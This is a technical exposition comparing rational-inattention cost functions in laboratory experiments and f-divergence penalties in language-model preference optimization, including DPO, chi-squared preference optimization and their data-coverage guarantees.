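| Accuracy (percent) | 5 points | 40 points | 70 points | 95 points |
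|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 67 | 71 | 72 | 75 |
| Chi-squared cost (α = −3) | 67 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shannon's cost (α = −1) | 67 | 99.6 | 99.99 | 99.9998 |
| α = 3 | 67 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| α = 24 | 67 | 72 | 73 | 74 |

The prediction from Shannon's cost is far off, and the one from the chi-squared cost is worse. Caplin and Dean had already found in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (2013) that people respond less to rewards than Shannon's cost implies.

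Average accuracy can mislead, however, because subjects differ. If a third of them found the task trivial and the rest found it hopeless, average accuracy would be 67 percent at every reward, even if each person had Shannon's cost. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each subject's accuracy across pairs of rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than Shannon's cost predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly faster. The slow response also appears in individuals, but it is much less extreme than in the average.

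### Changing the prior

Under any uniformly posterior-separable cost, a moderate change in the prior does not affect the best posteriors, and a large change makes people stop learning. Dean and Neligh tested this with 54 subjects, who guessed, for $10, whether there were 47 or 53 red balls. The prior probability of one of the two counts was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85.

The results are mixed. Under the theory, subjects should stop looking when the prior is already higher than the belief they reached when the two states were equally likely. Only about 30 percent of the subjects who should have stopped always chose the likelier state, compared with between 0 and 13 percent of those who should have kept looking. Among those who should have kept looking, posteriors changed little, and only one of six comparisons showed a difference significant at the 10 percent level. The failure to stop is weaker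 evidence against the theory than it seems, because displays vary in difficulty and a person who usually guesses may still notice an easy one.

### Similar states

In the last of the four experiments, 23 subjects said whether the display had at most 50 red balls or more than 50, for $10. The number of possible states ranged from 8 to 20. Because Shannon's cost is invariant under compression, it predicts the same accuracy with 51 red balls as with 60. But accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each additional ball of the majority colour.

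Every Csiszár cost shares this invariance, so changing f cannot fix the prediction. Neighbourhood-based costs, which add a cost for telling similar states apart, do much better, and some version of them describes 73 percent of the subjects best. They don't change the predictions for the two-state ball task, where explaining the slow response to rewards requires a different change.

### Estimating alpha

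Dean and Neligh tried two ways of flattening the response curve. One replaces Shannon's entropy with a Tsallis entropy whose best-fitting exponent is −11.4. The other keeps mutual information but raises it to a power, estimated at 4.2. The two costs score 56 and 55, respectively, on a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters, compared with 379 for Shannon's cost (lower is better). These scores are decisive evidence against Shannon's cost but don't distinguish between the two replacements, even though only the Tsallis cost is posterior-separable.

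In a symmetric task with two states, Ui's alpha costs give the same response curves as Tsallis costs. The exponent of −11.4 corresponds to an α of about 24, an estimate that assumes everyone has the same cost function. Ui re-estimated α from the same 10,400 choices, letting κ differ between subjects but keeping α common to all. This lowered the estimate to 3.18, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.24 to 4.73. Only 40 of the 52 subjects inform this estimate, because the best fit is pure guessing for nine of the others and perfect accuracy for the remaining three. Even with a separate κ for each person, a likelihood-ratio test strongly rejects Shannon's cost, with a statistic of 349 against a 5 percent critical value of 3.84.

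Setting α to 3 gives the chi-squared divergence with its two distributions swapped, Σ (p − q)²/(2p), which lies on the opposite side of KL from the ordinary chi-squared divergence. Under the ordinary one, accuracy in the ball task rises linearly with the reward, so anyone who still makes mistakes for 95 points should be right at most 53 percent of the time for 5 points. Many people are instead fairly accurate for small rewards and still make mistakes for large ones.

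The figure of 3 may partly reflect things other than the cost of attention. People who occasionally press the wrong key, whatever the reward, would also have a curve that flattens below 100 percent, and fitting the model to their answers would give a high α. Variation in difficulty between displays has a similar effect. People may also misjudge their own costs. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier. The amount rose with the reward for accuracy, but by less than it would have if they had judged their costs correctly. Someone who overestimates the effort of concentrating will respond too weakly to rewards under any cost function.

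### How much the data reveal about f

In a task with two equally likely states, no likelihood ratio can exceed 2, because each answer starts with probability one half. The experiments used to estimate α therefore don't measure the cost of making a rare action ten or a hundred times as likely. They mostly measure the cost of eliminating wrong answers. At α = 3, for example, reaching 90 percent accuracy takes a reward of 12.3κ. Of this, 12κ comes from the slope of f at the wrong answer's ratio of 0.2, and 0.3κ from its slope at the right answer's ratio of 1.8. The estimate's implications for rare actions depend on the assumption that f belongs to the power family.

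The comparison between chi-squared and Shannon also depends on the number of options. With five states and a reward of 2κ, a person is right 65 percent of the time under Shannon's cost but 52 percent under chi-squared. Someone guessing at random would be right only one fifth of the time, so chi-squared's heavier penalty on making rare actions more likely matters more than it does with two states. People with a chi-squared cost would respond more than people with Shannon's cost in the two-state ball task, but less over most of the range of rewards in a five-state task.

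Bloedel and colleagues prove that, at any single γ, infinitely many generators produce the same response curve. The response to each reward identifies only the difference between two slopes of f, and many pairs of slopes have the same difference. For example, chi-squared and the power-family member with exponent 3 give identical curves with two states. They are easy to distinguish with ten states, because the reward at which a person is always right is 10κ under chi-squared and 50κ under the power-family member.

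If γ varies enough, the response curves determine f completely. Tasks in which people guess among more and more states show how far they will raise the probability of a rare action. At a reward of κ, the right answer's ratio under Shannon's cost is 1.46 with two states, 2.32 with ten and 2.67 with a hundred, and it approaches e, the value of (f∗)′ at 1. Tasks in which people bet against one of many states reveal the other half of f, which governs how far they will lower an action's probability. The same data can test the whole class of Csiszár costs, because under any of them the required reward should be the sum of one term that depends only on the right actions' ratio and another that depends only on the wrong actions' ratio.

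The three main studies each kept γ fixed and fitted particular families of costs. The polygon experiment varied difficulty by making the two counts more alike, which makes the states harder to tell apart but leaves γ at one half. Varying γ would take a lot of data. With a hundred states and a reward of κ, accuracy under Shannon's cost is only 2.7 percent, and estimating the ratio with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 26,000 choices. The extra states would also have to be equally easy to tell apart, so an experiment could not simply add more possible numbers of balls.

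## Putting another divergence into preference optimization

In the laboratory tasks, the reward for a right answer satisfies w/κ = f′(right ratio) − f′(wrong ratio), so anyone who knows f can work out payoffs from choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way of fine-tuning language models, builds its training loss on the same equation. It expresses the difference in reward between two responses in terms of the model's probabilities, so developers don't need a separate reward model or the normalizer.

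### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the KL formula p = q exp(r/κ)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,a) = κ log( p(a|x)/q(a|x) ) + κ log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards matters, so the term cancels. Write t₊ for the likelihood ratio p/q of the response that people preferred and t₋ for the ratio of the one they rejected. The observed judgment then has probability σ(κ log t₊ − κ log t₋), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). DPO makes the judgments in the data as likely as possible by minimizing the average of

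−log σ( κ log t₊ − κ log t₋ ).

This is the usual way of fitting a reward model, with κ log(p/q) as the "implicit reward". Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality, because subtracting κ log Z(x) from any reward function puts it in this form without changing the predicted judgments or the best policy.

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

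κ σ(κ log t₋ − κ log t₊) [ ∇ log p(a₊) − ∇ log p(a₋) ].

The bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(…) is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong ordering, so pairs it already orders correctly have less influence. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the language model could degenerate.

Suppose people prefer one response 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and κ is 0.1. To fit this, t₊/t₋ must reach exp(10), or about 22,000. A language model produces a response one token (a word fragment) at a time, so small changes in the token probabilities multiply into a large ratio. If the response has 200 tokens, making each about 5 percent more likely is enough.

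The loss depends only on the quotient t₊/t₋, so it stays the same if both responses become a thousand times less likely. Training can therefore lower the probability of the preferred response, as long as the rejected one's falls by a larger factor. Huang and colleagues note that several research groups have seen this happen.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024) object in *f-PO* that the derivation assumes an optimal model, while a model early in training is far from optimal. This is only partly right, because Huang and colleagues prove that a model is always the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. Early in training, that reward matches people's preferences poorly.

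### Replacing the logarithm

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to other divergences. Under a general f-divergence penalty, every response with positive probability satisfies

r(x,a) = κ f′( p(a|x)/q(a|x) ) + λ(x).

The multiplier λ(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels as κ log Z(x) did, and the loss becomes

−log σ( κ f′(t₊) − κ f′(t₋) ).

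Wang and colleagues first tried writing the optimum with a normalizer outside the inverse of f′, the shortcut that works only for KL. With other divergences, the normalizer ends up inside f′ and doesn't cancel, a problem the multiplier form avoids.

The method requires f′ to be invertible and to be undefined at zero, which in practice means that it falls to minus infinity there. The second requirement comes from the rule that probabilities can't be negative. If a response has probability zero at the optimum, its reward only has to satisfy

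r(x,a) ≤ λ(x) + κ f′(0).

The gap between the two sides can differ across responses, so it doesn't cancel. If the slope at zero is infinite, every probability stays positive and the equation holds for every response.

The next table shows the implicit reward for each divergence, as a multiple of κ. Constants cancel in the loss, so only differences within a row matter.

| Divergence | f′(t) | Value at t = 0.01 | Value at t = 100 | Meets both requirements? |
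|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | log t | −4.6 | 4.6 | Yes |
| KL in the opposite direction | 1 − 1/t | −99 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log(2t/(1 + t)) | −2.0 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − 1/√t | −9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Chi-squared | t − 1 | −0.99 | 99 | No |
| Mixed chi-squared | t − 1 + log t | −5.6 | 103.6 | Yes |
| Total variation | −½ below 1, ½ above 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | No |

Total variation fails because its slope takes only two values. A response twice as likely as before fine-tuning and one 200 times as likely would have the same implicit reward.

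The table also shows how a model can fit a strong preference under each divergence. With KL in the opposite direction, making the rejected response 100 times less likely widens the difference in implicit reward by 99κ, while making the preferred response 100 times more likely adds only 0.99κ. Training can therefore fit almost any preference by making rejected responses less likely. Under chi-squared the two figures are swapped, so fitting a strong preference requires making the preferred response more likely.

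### Adding KL to chi-squared

Chi-squared fails the second requirement because its slope at zero is only −1. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, equally likely under the reference, and κ is 0.1. Each response's ratio must lie between 0 and 2, so their implicit rewards differ by at most 0.2. The predicted preference for the better response is then at most 55 percent. If people prefer it 73 percent of the time, no choice of probabilities fits the data.

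A real prompt has a vast number of possible responses, so preferred responses have much more room to rise. But removing a rejected response completely still lowers its implicit reward by only κ. The gradient also shrinks as a response becomes rarer, because the gradient of t is t times the gradient of log p. At t = 0.01, a rejected response gets one hundredth of the downward push it would get from the logarithm.

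Huang and colleagues repair this with the mixed penalty, whose slope is t − 1 + log t. Dropping the constant leaves the link function, their name for the function that replaces DPO's logarithm:

φ(z) = z + log z.

The two losses differ only in this function:

| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ( κ [ log t₊ − log t₋ ] ) |
| Chi-squared preference optimization | −log σ( κ [ t₊ + log t₊ − t₋ − log t₋ ] ) |

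The KL part can have a small weight. Huang and colleagues obtain the same theoretical guarantee with z + γ log z for any 0 < γ ≤ 1. The weight γ does affect behaviour, though. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 3κ, the worse one keeps a probability of 0.16 when γ is 1, but only 0.00005 when γ is 0.1.

Huang and colleagues also clip the difference inside σ to the range [−2R, 2R], where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, κ = 0.05 and t₋ = 1, the limit takes effect once t₊ reaches about 37, and the pair then stops influencing training. With DPO's logarithm, the same limit would take effect only at t₊ = exp(40). Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Square χPO* that the clipping mainly serves to tighten the theoretical bound slightly.

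### The effect on the gradient

Adding t to the link function changes the training step to

κ σ(−m) [ (1 + t₊) ∇ log p(a₊) − (1 + t₋) ∇ log p(a₋) ],

where m is the whole difference inside σ in the loss. Without clipping, the extra term has two opposing effects on a response whose ratio is large. It multiplies the gradient by 1 + t, but it also raises m in proportion to t, and σ(−m) then falls exponentially. The table gives the weight on ∇ log p(a₊), leaving out the common factor κ, for κ = 0.05 and t₋ = 1.

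| Preferred response's ratio t₊ | DPO | Chi-squared preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 10⁻¹⁹ |

The chi-squared version raises the probability of a preferred response faster than DPO at first, then almost stops. DPO keeps raising it at nearly the original rate, even when the response is already a thousand times as likely as under the reference model.

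The two effects work together when the rejected response has the large ratio. If t₋ is 100 and t₊ is 1, the weight on lowering the rejected response is 0.56 under DPO and about 100 under the chi-squared loss. The larger weight quickly corrects a rejected response whose probability is inflated, but it can make training unstable. The theoretical clipping would remove the correction, because m is −5.2 here, which would be clipped, and a clipped difference has no gradient.

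The extra linear term also discourages lowering both probabilities together. If t₊ is 2 and t₋ is 1, m is 1.69κ. Dividing both ratios by 1,000 lowers m to 0.69κ and raises the loss, whereas DPO's loss would not change. This helps only until the ratios become tiny, when the linear term is negligible.

Wrong labels do more damage under the chi-squared loss than under DPO's. Suppose someone marks the worse response as preferred by mistake, after training has made the better one a thousand times as likely as under the reference. The pair adds 0.88 to DPO's loss and about 50 to the unclipped chi-squared loss. Zhou and colleagues replace the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which can't exceed 1 for any pair. They keep the link function z + log z, so the penalty doesn't change.

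### A penalty or a target to match

In the methods above, the f-divergence penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, so changing f changes the best policy. Other methods with similar names use an f-divergence to compare a different pair of distributions.

Han and colleagues keep the KL penalty and therefore the target p∗ = q exp(r/κ)/Z. They use f to measure how far the tuned model is from this target, after raising both distributions' likelihood ratios to the power κ. They prove that every f yields p∗ if model capacity is unlimited and optimization is perfect. The choice of f matters only when the model doesn't reach the target, because f determines which deviations are penalized most.

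In the earlier three-response example, with a penalty weight of 0.02, the rare, overrated response has a probability of 0.858 under a KL penalty and 0.135 under a chi-squared penalty. If we instead use chi-squared to measure the model's distance from the KL target, the target probability is still 0.858.

DPO involves KL divergence both as a penalty and as a measure of how closely the model matches a target, with the arguments in opposite orders. The penalty is D_KL(p‖q), with the tuned model first. The matching objective minimizes a KL divergence with the target first, as maximizing the likelihood of data always does. Han and colleagues call this second direction "reverse KL", but most machine-learning papers use that name for the first.

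Their method needs a further simplification when the data contain only pairs and judgments. For each pair they treat the preferred response as having a target probability of 1 − δ and the rejected one as having δ, where δ is a small constant. With m = κ log t₊ − κ log t₋, the loss is

(1 − δ) f( σ(m)/(1 − δ) ) + δ f( σ(−m)/δ ).

Setting f(u) = −log u and letting δ shrink to zero gives DPO. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) points out that for other choices of f, the simplified loss generally has a different optimum. Suppose people prefer one response 73 percent of the time, so that the data contain the pair in both orders. With f(u) = u log u and δ = 0.01, minimizing the average loss gives m = (0.73 − 0.27) log 99 = 2.1, which corresponds to a preference of 89 percent. The model then behaves as if the reward difference were about twice its true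 size, and the result depends on the arbitrary constant δ.

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, use f to compare good responses with bad ones. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how each scores relative to the group. They define a distribution G over responses with above-average rewards and a distribution B over responses with below-average ones. The divergence between them is

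D_f(G‖B) = largest value, over functions T, of [ average of T under G − average of f∗(T) under B ].

Haldar and colleagues let T be an increasing function of κ log(p/q), so finding the best T means raising the likelihood ratios of good responses and lowering those of bad ones.

Their theorem guarantees a higher average reward than the reference model's. If the function linking T to κ log(p/q) suits the chosen divergence, the average also rises in every round until the model produces only responses with the highest reward. Chi-squared is among the divergences they list, but here it does not limit p/q. If the reward overrates a bad response, training with this guarantee moves the model toward that response. To reduce such exploitation of the reward's errors, they mix in a second loss based on human preference data.

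The results about penalties therefore don't apply to these methods. Those results include the linear growth of likelihood ratios under chi-squared, the cutoff below which actions disappear, and the data-efficiency guarantee of Huang and colleagues. A good benchmark score for some f as a matching objective also doesn't show that the same f would make a good penalty. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) and the work of Han and colleagues study an f-divergence other than the penalty.

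### Long responses

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text before it. The ratio t for the response is therefore the product of the token ratios, and log t is the sum of their logs. As a result, the KL divergence for a response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. The chi-squared divergence combines through the coverage coefficient, which is the average of t under p and equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. If the tokens are independent, the coefficient for the response is the product of the token coefficients.

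Suppose the reference model chooses between two equally likely options at every token, and the tuned model picks one of them 61.2 percent of the time.

| Measure | One token | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.025 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Coverage coefficient | 1.05 | 17,300 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.025 | 8,650 | 8 × 10²⁰ |

The two divergences are almost equal for one token but differ by a factor of more than 1,700 over 200 tokens. The KL divergence can't exceed the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, so if the changes to each token are independent and each has a coefficient of 1.05, the KL over 200 tokens is at most 9.8.

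A single change at the start of a response doesn't multiply in this way. If the tuned model always opens with a phrase that the reference uses half the time, and otherwise writes as before, the coverage coefficient is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.69, however long the response is. If the reference uses the phrase only 0.65 percent of the time, the KL divergence is 5.0, as in the 200-token example, but the coefficient is only 155. So for the same KL, chi-squared penalizes many small changes in wording far more heavily than one large change at the start.

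A chi-squared penalty on whole responses therefore leaves little room to change long ones. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and κ is 0.05, the mixed penalty keeps every ratio below roughly 21. Over 200 tokens, each token's probability can then rise by an average of 1.5 percent, compared with about 10 percent under KL with the same κ. To permit a ratio of exp(10), as in the DPO example above, the developer would have to lower κ to about 0.00005.

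Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can penalize each token separately, because the per-token penalties κ log(token ratio) add up to the penalty for the whole response. With a chi-squared penalty, each token's contribution depends on the ratios of all the other tokens. Raising one token's ratio from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the generator f(t) if the product of the other tokens' ratios is 1, and 14,900 if that product is 100.

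One could instead add up the chi-squared divergences of the separate next-token distributions. In the example, the sum is 5.0 for 200 tokens, almost the same as KL, and this approach avoids very large ratios. But the sum no longer measures how well the data cover whole responses, which was the reason for preferring chi-squared. Huang and colleagues apply their guarantee to models that write token by token, but they treat the whole response as a single action, with the product of the token ratios inside the link function.

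Taking the logarithm of the coverage coefficient also makes it additive across independent tokens. The result is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which isn't an f-divergence, so the choice rule and the loss above no longer apply.

### Estimating and clipping the ratio

In reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty, developers have to estimate the divergence from sampled responses. In the 200-token example, estimating the KL divergence to within 10 percent (one standard error) takes about 40 samples. The coverage coefficient takes about 460,000, because half of its value comes from fewer than one in 500 responses. A batch of 64 would usually contain none of those responses, so the estimated penalty would be misleadingly small until one appeared.

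Other divergences have the opposite problem, because they put very large penalties on responses that have become rare. An f-divergence can be estimated from the tuned model's own responses by averaging f(t)/t. For a response that has become 100 times less likely (t = 0.01), this is −4.6 for KL, with the generator t log t, and 460 for KL in the opposite direction, with the generator −log t. Wang and colleagues had this problem with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that also trains a network to predict future rewards. When they included a Jensen–Shannon penalty or KL in the opposite direction in the reward, the penalty fluctuated so much that the network couldn't learn to predict it accurately. Making the penalty a separate term of the loss instead worked better.

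In a reinforcement-learning version of their method, Huang and colleagues replace the ratio p/q in the penalty with p/(q + ηp), which cannot exceed 1/η. Without this smoothing, their guarantee would depend on the largest ratio that any candidate model could produce. At the largest η that the theorem allows, the penalty on a response can still reach eight times the highest possible reward, so it can outweigh the reward given to an overrated response.

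DPO and its variants don't need to estimate the divergence, because they use only the two ratios computed from each pair. But the chi-squared link uses the ratio t itself, so errors in q matter more. If the reference model understates a response's probability by a factor of 10, log t is too high by 2.3, while t is ten times too large. This can happen when the response pairs come from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference model on the preferred responses, so that q is closer to the source of the data.

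In their experiments with summaries of up to 200 tokens, Huang and colleagues found that large ratios could destabilize training. They therefore used the link function

exp( clip(α log z) ) + γ log z,

where "clip" keeps its argument between −88 and 20. The lower limit prevents numerical underflow. The upper one caps the first term at about 485 million, far above any ratio that the optimal policy would need.

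Huang and colleagues tried α = 1, which gives the mixed chi-squared link, and α = ¼, which replaces z with its fourth root. At a ratio of exp(10), the link's first term is 22,000 with α = 1 and 12 with α = ¼. Setting α = ¼ gives the power-family divergence with exponent 1.25, which lies between KL and chi-squared. They say that it has a similar guarantee but needs more data. They list an exponent of 1.25 for five of the six combinations of penalty weight and training length, and 2, the chi-squared value, for the other, so most of their comparisons with DPO tested the milder penalty.

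## Why a chi-squared penalty helps when preference data are sparse

The responses in preference data usually come from the reference model, so the fitted reward is accurate, on average, for responses that the reference model often generates. Tuning then moves the language model toward the highest-scoring responses, which may include some that hardly appear in the data. Huang and colleagues show that the chi-squared divergence measures how much accuracy the reward can lose as the model moves, and they use it to prove a guarantee that DPO lacks.

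### From the reference model to the tuned one

Let e(a) be the error in the estimated reward of response a, and let ε be the root mean squared error under the reference, so that ε² = Σ q(a) e(a)². Because p = qt, the average size of the error under a tuned model p is

Σ p|e| = Σ q t|e| ≤ √(Σ q t²) · √(Σ q e²) = √C · ε.

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and C is the coverage coefficient, the average of t under p. It equals 1 if p is the reference. If the tuned model writes only the best tenth of the reference's responses, with the same relative probabilities, C is 10. One can't improve the bound without knowing where the errors fall, because it holds with equality when the error is proportional to t.

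Suppose the reward is wrong by 1 for a response that the reference writes once in 10,000 times, and exact for all others. Then ε is 0.01. If the tuned model gives that response a probability of 0.5, the average error is 0.5. C is about 2,500, so the bound is also 0.5. The KL divergence of this model from the reference is only 3.9. If the reference instead writes the response once in a million times and the tuned model still gives it a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence rises to 6.2, while √C rises tenfold, from 50 to 500.

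Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Huang and colleagues work with pairs of responses, one drawn from p and one from q. The response from q has the same distribution as in the data, so the likelihood ratio for the pair is still t and the bound contains the same C.

### How the penalty cancels the error

Let p̂ be the policy that maximizes the estimated reward minus κ times the chi-squared divergence, which is (C − 1)/2. Compare it with any policy p* that we would like to match. Write J for average true reward, and Ĉ and C* for the two coverage coefficients. Since p̂ scores at least as well as p* on the penalized estimate, the only other source of loss is the error in the estimate under each policy. Hence

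J(p*) − J(p̂) ≤ ε√C* + κ(C* − 1)/2 + ε√Ĉ − κ(Ĉ − 1)/2.

The dangerous term is ε√Ĉ, because tuning may have pushed Ĉ very high. But the penalty subtracts a multiple of Ĉ itself, which grows faster than its square root. The difference ε√Ĉ − κĈ/2 is never more than ε²/(2κ), so

J(p*) − J(p̂) ≤ ε√C* + κC*/2 + ε²/(2κ).

The bound no longer depends on the coverage of the tuned model. The second term is a bias, which grows with the penalty weight because a high weight keeps p̂ from reaching p*. The third is the overoptimization error, which shrinks as the weight rises. With ε = 0.01 and C* = 4, the best weight is 0.005 and the bound is 0.04. A weight ten times higher or lower gives a bound of 0.121.

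A KL penalty can't cancel ε√Ĉ in this way, because √Ĉ can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. In the example above, making the overrated response 100 times rarer multiplied √C by 10 but added only 2.3 to the KL divergence.

The mixed penalty keeps the cancellation, and its KL part merely adds to the bias. The KL divergence is at most twice the chi-squared divergence, so the bias at most triples. (Huang and colleagues' proof uses a tighter inequality, without the factor of two. It fails for a policy that always picks one of two equally likely responses, where KL is 0.69 and chi-squared 0.5, but the correction affects only a constant.)

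For rewards between 0 and R, the earlier caps on p/q are roughly 1 + R/κ under the mixed penalty and exp(R/κ) under KL. They also limit C, which is an average of p/q. With the mixed penalty's cap alone, the loss would shrink as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons. The cancellation improves this rate to n^(−1/2).

### The coverage theorem

The argument also covers chi-squared preference optimization, because the tuned model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. Let L = log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of candidate models and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Let V be the largest difference in implicit reward that any candidate assigns to two responses. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to numerical constants,

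J(p*) − J(p̂) ≲ V e^(2R) √(C*L/n) + κC* + V² e^(4R) L/(κn)

for every p* at once. With the best price for a given p*, this becomes

J(p*) − J(p̂) ≲ V e^(2R) √(C*L/n).

The number of comparisons needed to come within a gap g of p* therefore grows as C*/g². For a given gap, it depends only on how well the data cover p*, a condition known as single-policy concentrability. If some good policy has a coverage coefficient of 2, it doesn't matter that other candidates have coefficients in the millions. The same result applies when p* is the reference policy, whose coefficient is 1, so tuning can't make the model much worse than it was.

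The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the largest coefficient among all candidates. It requires data on every response that any candidate might favour, including bad ones, because nothing in DPO prevents it from choosing a response whose reward was estimated from little or no data.

### A wrong guess about an unseen response

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses to one prompt. With n = 100 comparisons, the numbers are as follows.

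| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and excellent | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and worthless | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| Common and worthless | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The developer considers just two reward functions, the true one and the one in the last column, which swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. One hundred comparisons contain 200 responses, and the chance that none of them is rare is 0.99^200, or 13 percent. If none is rare, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the developer may choose the wrong one.

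No method could find the excellent response from such data. But always giving the decent response earns 0.5 and has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so a good method should earn nearly that much. The next table shows what each method does with the wrong reward.

| Price κ | DPO: decent response | DPO: overrated response | DPO: true reward | Chi-squared method: decent response | Chi-squared method: overrated response | Chi-squared method: true reward |
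|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The untuned reference gets a reward of 0.255, so DPO does worse than no tuning at the two lower values of κ. At κ = 0.1, it also lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the decent one, which falls from 0.5 to 0.40. This is another way DPO can make preferred responses less likely. The fitted reward extrapolates to a response nobody has compared, raising that response's probability and lowering all the others.

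### Can a better price rescue DPO?

At κ = 0.2, DPO does slightly better than the chi-squared method. But when each method uses its best κ, the chi-squared method reaches a true reward of 0.478 (at κ of about 0.07), compared with 0.418 for DPO (at κ of about 0.22). In the four-response example, DPO's loss shrinks at the rate 1/√n if the developer sets κ to 1/log n. It is therefore evidence against DPO only when κ is below about 1/(2 log n), which is 0.109 for n = 100.

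To show that larger KL penalty weights also lead to a loss, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt. The reference model again gives a decent response half the time, but its reward is only ζ = log 2/(2 log n), or 0.075 for n = 100, and all other responses earn 0. At any penalty weight above 1/(2 log n), the KL formula at most doubles the odds of the decent response, so its probability is at most two thirds and the model loses at least ζ/3 on this prompt. A smaller weight would reduce this loss but cause overoptimization on the first prompt. Both prompts share one weight, so DPO loses at least an amount proportional to 1/log n whatever the weight.

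For the chi-squared method, the theorem gives a loss of order 1/√n. Halving that loss takes four times as many comparisons, whereas halving 1/log n requires squaring n. At n = 100 the difference is modest, with an average loss over the two prompts of 0.057 for DPO and 0.024 for the chi-squared method, each at its best penalty weight. At a million comparisons, DPO's lowest loss is still about 0.006, while the chi-squared method reaches 0.00003 with κ = 0.002.

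This answers the objection as far as a general guarantee is concerned, but the result has limits. The reward ζ changes with n, so the result doesn't show that DPO keeps failing on any one problem as n grows. The failure also requires an unlucky sample and an unlucky choice between two equally good fits. Finally, the construction wouldn't apply if each prompt had its own penalty weight, although the developer would need to know which prompts the data cover poorly.

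Another proposed repair adds a supervised term to DPO's loss. The term rewards the model for giving high probability to the reference's responses. Earlier work proved a coverage guarantee for this combination, but the proof assumes that the set of possible reward functions is convex, which isn't true for neural networks. In the two-prompt example, the supervised term has the same value for both candidate models, so adding it at any weight leaves the difference between their losses unchanged.

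### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the candidate models include the ideal policy under the mixed penalty. Equivalently, some candidate's implicit reward must match the true one, apart from a constant for each prompt. If every candidate's implicit reward is wrong for some kind of response, more data won't correct the error.

The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this formula, people prefer a response whose reward is higher by 5 in 99.3 percent of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 6 in 99.8 percent, so telling these gaps apart takes a great many comparisons. Previous guarantees under the formula contain the same exponential factor. The constants are large even when rewards are small. With R = 1, V = 2, C* = 2 and L = 10, which allows for 1,100 candidate models and a 5 percent chance of failure, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 takes about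 two billion comparisons. The theorem is useful for understanding how the data requirement scales, but not for estimating how much data a particular project needs.

V can also be large, because nothing automatically limits a language model's implicit rewards. In principle, one could discard every candidate whose implicit rewards differ by more than 2R, but this would require checking all pairs of responses. Huang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning version avoids V by using an explicit reward model with a bounded range. This version adds an error from sampling prompts, which developers can reduce by sampling more prompts, since these need no human labels.

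The best penalty weight depends on C* and on the true rewards, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from the data. A weight proportional to 1/√n works without that knowledge, but the bound then grows with C* instead of √C*. For a policy with C* = 10, the same guarantee then takes ten times as much data as it would with the best weight.

Coverage can be poor for long responses. In the earlier 200-token example, small changes to each token gave a coverage coefficient of 17,300, so matching the changed model to a given accuracy could take 17,300 times as many comparisons as matching the reference model.

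The guarantee also fails if preferences don't come from a reward. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no response is best. Researchers then look for a minimax winner, the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against other policies. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a winner isn't enough to guarantee finding one. They construct two problems in which the likelihood ratio of a winner never exceeds 2, yet every algorithm fails by a fixed amount on at least one of them, however much data it has.

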